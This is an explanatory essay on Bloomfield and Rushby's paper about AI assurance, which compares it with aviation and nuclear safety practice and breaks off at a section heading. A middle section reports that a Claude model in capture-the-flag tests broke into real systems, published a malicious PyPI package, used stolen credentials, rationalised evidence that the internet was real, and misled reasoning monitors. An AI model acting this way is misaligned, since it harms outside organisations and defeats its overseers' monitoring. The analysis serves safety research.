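# Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's "Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong" (2025)

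## What is the paper, and how do engineers justify trust in a critical system?

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) is a 31-page paper that compares how AI developers vouch for the safety of their models with how engineers vouch for critical systems such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear reactors. A critical system is one whose failure can cause grave harm. Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system will keep a stated property, such as not causing a given harm more often than a stated rate. It usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. "Safety case" is the older and narrower name for the same thing.

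Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and both wrote about assuring AI software as early as 1988, Bloomfield for a nuclear-industry volume and Rushby in a report that NASA also issued. Still, they describe themselves as outsiders who use AI but do not research or develop it. They write confidently about aircraft and reactors, but on AI they mostly propose topics for others to take further.

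A conference on safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers publish how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, prompted the paper. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, held the conference in Berkeley in November 2024. Six months earlier, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish such frameworks, define in them when a risk becomes intolerable, and keep improving their methods. Bloomfield and Rushby addressed two of the organisers' questions. The first was how developers can strengthen the existing frameworks and adapt good practice from other industries. The second was how the frameworks must change as models grow more capable, especially once a model can pose intolerable risks. The finished paper is dated 16 December 2024, and they posted it online three weeks later.

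"Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong" opens by warning that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others with a stake in the outcome. The paper then organises its analysis around four questions: what is the system, how good does it have to be, how does criticality change the way engineers build it, and how much should anyone trust it? To answer the first, analysts have to draw a system boundary between what they treat as the system, including people and organisations, and what they leave out. They can easily miss a hazard outside that boundary.

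AI researchers use "safety" for a wide range of harms, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep the classical meanings of safety and security. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. An autopilot that dives for no reason is a safety problem. Tampering with the autopilot is a security problem, and it becomes a safety problem too if it makes the aeroplane dive. By these definitions, a chatbot that invents a drug dose is unsafe even if nobody attacked or misused it.

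### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise traditional safety engineering in eight steps and draw most of their examples from aircraft. An autopilot can illustrate all eight. Some of the detail below comes from their longer companion report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025).

1. Engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this covers the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors with the ways they fail and how often, and the other systems and people it deals with. The people are mostly trained pilots. Many critical systems never have to allow for use by the untrained public.

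2. They write system requirements, which state what the system must achieve in that environment and leave open how. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, the autopilot must keep the aeroplane's altitude within some range.

3. They carry out a hazard analysis. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. One common method works through a list of guidewords: what might happen if this output came late, came out wrong or never came at all? Analysts must also look for parts that each work as intended but interact badly. No method guarantees a complete list, and the quality of the result depends heavily on the analysts' skill and experience.

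4. They set safety requirements, which constrain the system's behaviour and limit how often it may fail. For the gravest failures in civil aviation, the limit is that nobody should expect even one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Safety requirements also call for defence in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure causes an accident.

5. Requirements validation follows: showing that the safety requirements, if met, would remove or reduce every identified hazard. This step loops back on itself. A fire-suppression system in the electronics bay deals with the hazard of fire, but the suppression system can fail too, and that failure goes on the list of hazards. The engineers repeat the round until the list settles.

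6. A system specification describes how the system will work. For altitude hold it would say which sensors the computer reads and how it turns a deviation into a movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. An engineer who spots a possible hazard while writing it reports this to the systems engineers, who may reopen the validation.

7. The developers build the system and verify it. Verification means showing that the specification and the built system meet the safety requirements. The companion report divides the job into three checks: that the specification fits the requirements, that the implementation fits the specification, and that anything nobody asked for, such as the unused functions of a software library, does no harm. Some verification takes place before the flight. Some can take place during it, through a guard, a separate component that checks another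 component's behaviour while it runs and can block or correct it. The more critical the system, the more independent of the developers the verifiers have to be.

8. An assurance case draws the evidence from all of this together. Other people can then challenge it, and an authority can decide whether the aeroplane may enter service.

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between verification and validation. Verification compares one human product with another, such as code with its specification or a specification with its requirements, and engineers can in principle do it perfectly. Validation compares a document with the world, and nobody has a complete list of what can happen there. Bloomfield and Rushby rate hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case as the most important, difficult and failure-prone parts of the process.

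### Where aircraft accidents come from

Bloomfield and Rushby support that rating with aviation's record. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry verifies its software by quite elementary means, namely code review, automated scans for errors, and testing. They attribute the failures to requirements validation, often because of organisational failings that led to a mistake in the description of the environment, the system requirements, the hazard analysis or the safety requirements. They cite no survey of accidents to support this sweeping claim. It also makes sense only for accidents in which the aeroplane's own systems played a part, since pilots and maintenance crews cause accidents too.

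Bloomfield and Rushby use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Its flight-control software included MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too steep. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aeroplanes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. They think the crashes happened because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

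The official findings support them. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the decision to design MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor (quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration's own review (FAA, 2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its commands as the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified another problem in its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board was concerned that the pilots, who faced several alarms at once, had not responded as the hazard assessments for the flight controls assumed they would. The description of the environment was therefore wrong about how pilots would respond, which made the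 hazard analysis wrong too. Checking the code more carefully against its specification would not have helped.

A later incident, on 30 October 2025, is a harder test of the claim. A JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aeroplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot corrected the descent after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French investigation bureau, BEA.

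The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computer, which moves the control surfaces. Four weeks later, Airbus reported in an alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), that solar flares could disturb this computer when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions were not vulnerable. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to older software before the next flight. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* puts the number of potentially affected aircraft at about 6,000.

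In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Dewi Daniels, who helped write the main standard for airborne software, considers whether this was a failure of validation or of verification. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. Engineers have long known of this hazard, and regulators have published guidance on it. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, his team kept three copies of every critical value so that the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. He suspects, though he admits he is guessing, that L104 introduced a new function that lacked this kind of protection and that the computer's other channels did not cross-check.

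Even if his guess is right, whether the event counts against Bloomfield and Rushby's claim depends on what the safety requirements for L104 said. If they never called for protecting the new function's data, validation failed, as Bloomfield and Rushby would expect. If they did call for it, which the existing guidance makes plausible, and the software went into service without it, verification failed, and only luck or the remaining layers of protection prevented an accident. The NTSB had not finished its investigation when Daniels wrote in May 2026. In *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued that July, the European regulator EASA still calls the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim survives partly because it is about accidents and the NTSB classes this event as an incident. The claim is also hard to refute, because an investigator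 can redescribe many software faults as missing requirements.

The episode illustrates the loop in the fifth step because the update, like the fire-suppression system, was a safety measure that seems to have introduced a new hazard. Airbus's alert lists L104 under a programme named "Safety Beyond Standard". In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, engineers on a system-safety mailing list pointed to a press report that the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

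### Why AI strains the steps

An aircraft manufacturer can work through all eight steps because it knows where its aircraft will fly and how their computers produce their outputs. AI weakens both kinds of knowledge, and Bloomfield and Rushby link each problem to particular steps.

Specification and verification (steps 6 and 7) are harder for AI systems because nobody writes down the rules that a machine-learning system follows. Developers train it on examples, by experiment, until it performs well, and the result is largely opaque even to them. Conventional verification depends on understanding how an implementation will behave in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. Daniels's team could protect the critical values with three copies because a hazard analysis of the software had told them which values were critical. Engineers can rarely list the critical values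 in a large neural network, where billions of numerical settings jointly produce each output, so they test the system from outside instead. Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives very little confidence, which is why they want guards around the system.

This difficulty affects any system with a learned component, even one with a narrow job such as steering a car. General-purpose models add another. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "foundation model" for a large model that other companies build into their own products. Its developer cannot know what all those products will be, and the same model may summarise contracts in one office and advise patients in another. Hazards lie in the environment, so a developer who does not know the environment cannot complete the first five steps, from describing it to validating the safety requirements. A relevant precedent is aviation, where the FAA certifies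 aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building the applications must carry out those five steps themselves. The model's developer can help by making general claims about the model, but the paper leaves open which claims would help those companies most. The companion report includes a request that AI developers provide interfaces through which others can build the models into assured systems.

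That division of labour means that the knowledge the eight steps require is split between companies. The company that builds a medical adviser on somebody else's model can describe the clinic, the patients and the hazards, but it usually knows even less than the model's developer about why the model answers as it does. The developer can study the model's inner workings but has no clinic to analyse. In aviation, one manufacturer answers for the whole aeroplane before a regulator lets it fly, but with a foundation model, someone has to bring together the different companies' knowledge before anyone can write an assurance case for the adviser.

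## Is AI assurance looking at the right risks?

Bloomfield and Rushby's first concern about AI assurance is that when one company builds a model and another builds the product, each can finish its own checks without anybody examining the whole. Aviation regulators judge software only as part of a particular aeroplane, because hazards lie in the environment. They also expect general good quality from the software, such as disciplined coding and thorough testing, much as they expect sound metal in a wing. Bloomfield and Rushby find that most discussion of AI assurance concerns this general quality and leaves out the particular system in which the AI will be used.

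### Where the system ends

A common cause of failure in complex systems is drawing the system's boundary around the equipment alone or, in AI, around the algorithm. This leaves out the people who adapt to the system and find unplanned uses for it, as well as the service that delivers it. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and a model that millions of people reach through one company's servers could also fail them all at once. Bloomfield and Rushby add that these mundane failures use up part of a risk budget. If the public will tolerate a certain amount of harm from a service, and outages already account for half of it, the model's own errors must stay within the other half.

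A wider system boundary can reveal hazards that a narrow one leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby's companion report cites Jatho and colleagues, who examined a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and a face-recognition system used in criminal justice. They used a hazard-analysis method that covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, and found previously unrecognised social hazards in both cases.

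Four incidents at Anthropic are a harder test of the boundary claim. Anthropic's Claude models were taking "capture-the-flag" tests, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the test environments, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and the fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

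The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behavior match what people intend. That diagnosis fits Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. Everything in the tests was fictional, so they looked harmless, but only to someone who left the network and the contractor outside the system boundary. An analyst working through a list of guidewords would have asked what happens if the isolation is missing.

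Six weeks later Anthropic revised the diagnosis, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Other instances of the model, shown single outputs from the incident without the history, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had pursued its task recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during separate tests by the UK AI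 Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Those testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what it did.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents, and that a model should behave well when other layers fail. Defence in depth needs both. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which left isolation and the model's own conduct as the main protections, and both failed because the isolation was missing and the models behaved badly. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that nobody should have relied on the model's conduct and that the testers needed another layer outside the model, since the purest form of their approach gives an AI component no credit for good behaviour. But an outside layer can repeat the model's error. When Anthropic tried new monitors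 that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. The wide boundary explains how the incidents became possible, but the model itself still needs work.

### Malicious users and mediocre machines

Nobody in those tests had bad intentions, and Bloomfield and Rushby think policymakers pay too little attention to harm that nobody intends. They credit the interim scientific report for the Seoul summit with covering a broad list of risks and treating safety as a property of systems. But its writers lacked the time to cover "narrow AI", the kind found in ordinary products and services. Bloomfield and Rushby object that companies may now use frontier models instead of custom-built software for narrow jobs, so the hazards of those jobs are also part of frontier safety.

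Bloomfield and Rushby find the Seoul commitments narrower still. They read them as focused on existential risks that malicious users might cause with hypothetical future systems close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks). This reading is harsh, because the promise to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable does not in itself rule out accidents or harm caused by ordinary users.

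Alongside these risks, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the harms of what they call AFGI, "artificial fairly general (or fairly good) intelligence", meaning AI near today's level that is good enough for wide use despite flaws that can do damage. People may lose their jobs to merely adequate systems that may do the work worse. Mediocre information may spread until people feel they already know everything and stop trusting institutions. According to the companion report, careful journalism already struggles to compete with machine-written press releases that pass for news. Bloomfield and Rushby think such harms could reverse decades of human progress even if nobody uses AI maliciously.

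A minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it often enough. If one answer in a million did some harm, a service that gave a billion answers a day would do harm a thousand times a day. But Bloomfield and Rushby do not estimate how likely or severe any of the AFGI harms are, and they do not carry out the hazard analysis that they ask of others. Their list shows that the Seoul agenda is incomplete, but not which risks deserve the most money or attention.

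### Choosing what to prepare for

A developer who does not know how customers will use a model can assume the worst case of a hostile environment, dangerous applications and catastrophic results. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as a plausible approach, but they complain that nobody has explained how the Seoul signatories chose their particular worst cases. Other well-known studies consider healthcare, law and education, and identify very different hazards, such as unfairness. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want an open assessment across many applications, followed by detailed work on representative ones, including a full hazard analysis and validated safety requirements. They argue that only such worked cases can show whether a proposed assurance technique is useful.

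Even one application can face endless combinations of circumstances. Nuclear engineers handle this with design basis events, which are justified worst cases that bound what a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest projectile that might hit the reactor building. A plant that survives the largest wave should also survive smaller ones. Security engineers similarly use design basis threats, which describe the attackers a system must resist. For a medical adviser built on a language model, the worst cases might include the most misleading patient record a clinic could plausibly supply and the longest outage during which patients would still depend on the service.

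The method does not transfer perfectly to AI. Engineers can rank waves by height, but nobody has a scale for ranking confusing conversations so that preparing for one would cover all the milder ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be difficult to list enough events for AI, and that judging which events are credible is hard in any field. Developers using the method would still have to write down which events they have prepared for, and outsiders could then point to the ones they have missed.

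### How much risk, and who decides

Once engineers know the hazards, somebody has to decide how often each can be allowed to cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a social and political decision, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They point to Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led to an official account of how the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, decides which risks are tolerable. Tolerance also differs between technologies and countries. People accept more deaths from cars than from trains or aircraft, and Americans tolerate a level of gun deaths that many other societies do not.

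Bloomfield and Rushby write that the tolerability of being killed by a self-driving car "has been judged to be 100 times less" than that of being killed in an accident that a human driver starts. They give no source for the figure, but the experience of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, fits the general idea that people tolerate less harm from self-driving cars. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to company figures quoted by Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. California nevertheless barred them from its freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says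 that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

An 82% reduction means a rate between five and six times lower than the human rate, and a 95% reduction means a rate 20 times lower. A hundredfold reduction would be 99%. The comparison is loose, because Waymo's figures are for injuries and the hundredfold remark is about deaths. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the usual American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths could not demonstrate a hundredfold improvement.

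The injury figures look sounder. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS warns that researchers can't compare the two directly until they correct for differences in what companies and human drivers report. The researchers had to discard roughly a quarter of the reported crashes because some were duplicates and others weren't true crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

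California acted on particular hazards in a particular environment without disputing the average, and the same cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars had kept entering construction zones. To return to the freeways, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A good average does little to reassure road workers, who bear the risk without using the service. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed by Sataua, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the older miles may have been driven by a different system. He thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

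### Planning for failure

Engineers also plan for what happens after something goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby use a four-state model, which their companion report explains with a train. A fault moves the system from the OK state to an error state, in which something inside it is wrong but has not caused harm. If nobody corrects the error, the system may fail safely, as when the train halts and the operator takes it out of service, or unsafely, as when the train crashes. Rigorous development keeps the system out of the error state, and fault tolerance returns it from error to OK. Failure management steers it towards a safe failure. Resilience brings it back from an unsafe failure, perhaps at great cost, as when a railway revises its signalling after a crash.

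In the PyPI incident, the open internet connection was the error. Test environments from the same contractor had such connections as early as January 2026, and nobody noticed until July. Nothing reversed the error or made the failure safe. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage. But the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins themselves.

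Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two types of resilience. Type 1 covers events within the design basis, and engineers often achieve it with spare components and fault tolerance. Type 2 covers events beyond the design basis, including those that people dismissed as incredible or never imagined. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was higher than its designers had allowed for, so the plant needed Type 2 resilience. More varied and better-connected systems may cope better with surprises, but they cost more and may handle expected events less well. Extra connections can also spread a failure, so Bloomfield and Rushby insist that resilience mechanisms must loosen the links between parts.

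The four states suit acute harms, which happen at a definite moment. With chronic harms, such as creeping unemployment or a slow loss of trust in institutions, there is no clear point when society passes from OK to error, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, it may be hard to reverse. The companion report proposes that citizen groups, government institutes, international organisations and regulators monitor AI's effects on society as well as the technology. It also claims that nobody foresaw any of the new society-wide hazards of recent computer systems until the harm was done, and gives the example of the surveillance that pays for free web services. If that is right, hazard analysis will miss many of the AFGI harms too, and monitoring and recovery matter more.

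### The dispute over existential risk

The 2024 paper asks policymakers to consider near-term harms alongside existential ones. Ten months later, Bloomfield and Rushby went much further in a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They called the disproportionate attention to speculative, long-term existential risks a distraction "amounting to regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The idea here is that talk of extinction leaves AI companies free to do other kinds of harm. In the companion report, four months earlier, the charge had appeared only in a footnote, as "a contrary point of view" to their own opinion that most government measures seemed well-intentioned.

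Bloomfield and Rushby give three reasons for their scepticism. First, they argue that an existential threat demands massive assurance even if it is improbable, yet regulators focus on trivial tests and on protections inside the models, when the real response would have to come from outside. Second, they believe that AGI is remote. The companion report argues that AGI requires an ability to build and use general models of the world, which language models lack, and that language models are already nearing the limits of what greater size can achieve. Third, they hold that humanity owes its power more to cooperation than to intelligence, so people can act together to outwit machines until machines can form teams with shared goals. The companion report acknowledges that this depends on people's willingness to act together, and cites people in Germany in 1933 who thought they could exploit a dangerous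 force and still control it.

The first reason is a good criticism of current tests, but it supports doing more work on existential risk. The forecast that AGI is far off is weaker than it looks, because the companion report also describes the timing of true AGI as unknowable. In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that AFGI capabilities had developed "at a remarkable rate" in the six months after its first edition. They single out chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model breaks a problem into smaller steps and solves them in turn, and distillation, in which developers use a powerful model to improve a weaker one. Neither advance depends on making models bigger, so progress could continue even if increasing their size stopped helping. Anthropic reported that in the 2026 test incidents, Claude models worked on their tasks for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. This evidence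 does not show that AGI is close, but it gives little reason to be confident that it is far off.

The companion report itself contains the best argument for early attention to existential risk. It concedes that resilience does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible. For such systems, it suggests early warnings and the detection of near misses, so that controls can take effect before development reaches a critical stage. Somebody has to build those warnings before the danger arrives, when it still looks speculative.

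The risk from present models may also be low largely because their capabilities are limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. If they are right, this protection will weaken as the models improve.

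To support the charge of regulatory capture, Bloomfield and Rushby would need to show that attention to existential risk has crowded out other regulation, and their position paper gives no evidence that it has. Their companion report describes a European Union law that grades AI applications by risk and also places duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They also concede there that the full International AI Safety Report of 2025 covers far more than its predecessor, the Seoul interim report. Governments can evidently work on both kinds of risk, although they may still divide their money badly.

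Most of what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend does not depend on when AGI arrives. A hospital using AI needs a wide system boundary and a hazard analysis either way, and the public should have a say in which risks it bears. But the forecast does affect whether they are right to rank near-term harms above existential ones, to use the word "distraction", and to be confident that society could recover from AI's failures or resist a hostile system. If AGI is close, their own rule that assurance must grow with the stakes would require far more work on existential risk than anyone now does.

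Their requests to governments and safety institutes are mostly about scope. The 2024 paper calls for open assessment of hazards across many applications and careful definitions of "catastrophic" and "existential". It says corporate and national commitments should cover representative risks as well as worst cases, and companies should develop their safety frameworks with the firms that build applications. It also warns that companies without a framework will feel pressure to copy existing ones instead of thinking the issues through themselves. The position paper asks governments to focus regulation on the deployed system and its use, and to encourage whole-system assurance cases that extend today's "model cards", the short documents in which developers describe a model. It also asks them to prioritise tools and evidence for "risk owners", the organisations that must answer for the harm if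 a system fails.

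## Why do testing and fine-tuning fall short, and what should be added?

A developer who has found the right hazards still has to show that the system will avoid them. Developers mostly test a model from outside, often by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They then correct the problems they find by fine-tuning, a further round of training. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that although both methods improve models, neither gives enough reason to trust a system that could do grave harm.

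An assurance case has to establish how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that judgment. Engineers often express safety as a failure rate, such as less than one critical failure in a billion hours. Someone who is 95% confident in such a figure expects to be wrong one time in twenty. A model may be extremely safe even though nobody has good grounds for believing it. If either safety or confidence is too low for the hazard involved, the engineers may have to change the design.

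### What testing can show

The billion-hour target comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. If no catastrophic failure is to be expected in all that flying, the failure rate must be no higher than about one per billion hours.

Suppose engineers tried to demonstrate this by testing alone. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and they know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours without failing are about even. This follows from a simple model in which the system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and every rate seemed equally plausible before the test. The chance of m more hours without failure is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours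 of testing without failure, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

Suppose red-teamers try 3,000 times to get a dangerous answer from a model and fail every time. If their attempts were a random sample of real use, they could be 95% confident that the model gives a dangerous answer less than about once in 1,000 requests. At that rate, a billion requests could still produce up to a million dangerous answers. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, they would need about three billion attempts without a dangerous answer. Real red-team attempts are not a random sample, because testers look for weak points. Failure by skilled attackers may therefore be stronger evidence of safety than this calculation suggests, but nobody can say how much stronger.

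Some AI applications need only modest assurance rather than aviation's standard, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing could be enough for these if the tests are statistically valid. Valid testing is demanding even for a target of one failure in 1,000, because testers must draw their cases at random from real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. Typical AI benchmarks do not meet these conditions. For existential risks, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a failure rate of one in a trillion might be needed, though they describe all such figures as speculative.

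### Prior confidence and deployment in stages

Aircraft makers avoid the 115,000 years of testing because they have already examined the system's design and construction, and have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if engineers are 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours without a failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10n hours without one. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, updates a prior belief with new evidence and assumes the worst about whatever the prior belief does not specify.

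The prior raises the chance of another 10n clean hours from one in eleven, or about 9%, under the earlier formula to about 96%, even on the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. Testing contributes little to that 96%. A system without faults never fails, so someone who is 95% sure that a system has none is already at least 95% sure that it will run cleanly for any length of time. The method therefore depends on the grounds for that initial 95% confidence.

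Manufacturers also don't need to justify a billion hours on the first day. In the first year, the few aircraft in service fly perhaps 100,000 hours in total, so 10,000 failure-free test hours are enough. If that year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a prediction of a million more, and so on through the life of the fleet. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts this "bootstrapping" only when it starts from justified prior confidence. He also objects that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

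Staged deployment has been recommended outside aviation too. *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends phasing in AI systems to build confidence and experience. But if developers have no prior confidence in a system, a year without failures gives only even odds that the next year will also be free of failures.

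A later report for the same regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) by the safety consultancy Adelard, explains why the prior is so hard to obtain for AI. Britain's nuclear industry justifies a computer system in two ways, by showing that its makers followed excellent practice and by having independent assessors examine it. With AI, good practice is still unsettled, and following it may not prevent faults, because nobody can trace the designers' intentions into a trained model. Independent assessors mostly have to test the model from outside. Its outputs can change abruptly between similar inputs, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence.

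This supports Bloomfield and Rushby, but it may not be fully independent. Bloomfield co-wrote a 2010 history of safety cases from "an Adelard perspective", and the authors' names are withheld from the published report.

Adelard identifies another obstacle to staged deployment. Retraining can unpredictably change a model's behaviour, even on inputs unrelated to the retraining, so a good record with one version is weak evidence about the next.

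### Why fixing failures may leave the worst ones

Developers could try to make up for weak testing by fixing every failure that appears in use. Aviation does this well. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect. How well this works depends on the number of faults and how rare each one is.

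Koopman compares two systems that each suffer a serious failure about once in a million demands. The first has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion. Over a billion demands, each system fails about 1,000 times. In the first system, each fault causes about ten of those failures, so developers who fix every fault they have seen leave almost none behind. In the second, nearly every failure comes from a different fault. The developers fix about 1,000 faults, or 1% of the total, and the system still fails almost as often as before.

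Bloomfield and Rushby think language models resemble the second system. They argue that training a model to suppress harmful answers is bound to be imperfect because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects. They expect better models to make fewer minor errors, but see little reason to expect serious failures to decline much. They support this with no measurements of language models. Developers could collect such measurements by recording how often each failure recurs. A long list of failures with few repeats would suggest that many more remain undiscovered.

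Koopman's example also assumes that each repair removes one fault and does nothing else. That is roughly true of ordinary code, but fine-tuning affects a model's behaviour on all inputs. Adelard expects such changes to introduce new errors as well as change or remove existing ones. Fine-tuning might therefore remove or add rare faults that nobody has seen. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic simulated the PyPI incident, but that behaviour was common enough to measure. The improvement is not evidence about a fault that appears once in 100 billion requests.

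### Guards, safe regions and second opinions

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to put the AI inside a system that stays safe when the AI goes wrong. Their main tool is the guard, which checks the AI's output. When checking an answer is easier than producing one, the guard can be much simpler than the AI. For example, an AI program may plan a drone's route in a way that nobody can understand. An ordinary navigation system can still check whether the drone is inside its permitted airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can assure both systems by conventional means, without trusting the planner. Conventional software can also check some of the schedules, designs and programs that AI produces.

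The permitted airspace is a simple example of a viability domain, a region of operation in which the system remains safe. A guard can monitor the edges of such a region with only a few measurements. For example, a reactor's protection system measures temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without needing a detailed picture of the core.

Nuclear plants have layers of protection. The control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if necessary. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee the full safety target, but the other two keep disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. A main AI system would drive, a second AI system would be dedicated to safety, and a conventional emergency brake would act last.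 With only the brake as backup, the car might stop violently for a cardboard box that the second system could have avoided by changing lanes earlier as a precaution.

Engineers can also build a diverse replica, a second version developed independently, and compare its results with those of the first. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But their failures may not be independent, because some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a Cruise driverless taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case. If the second system failed in just one in ten of the cases where the first failed, both would fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand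 times more often than if their failures were independent. It isn't feasible to measure how often both fail together when failures are this rare. Diversity therefore probably makes a system much safer, but it adds less to confidence in the system.

### When the guard needs AI too

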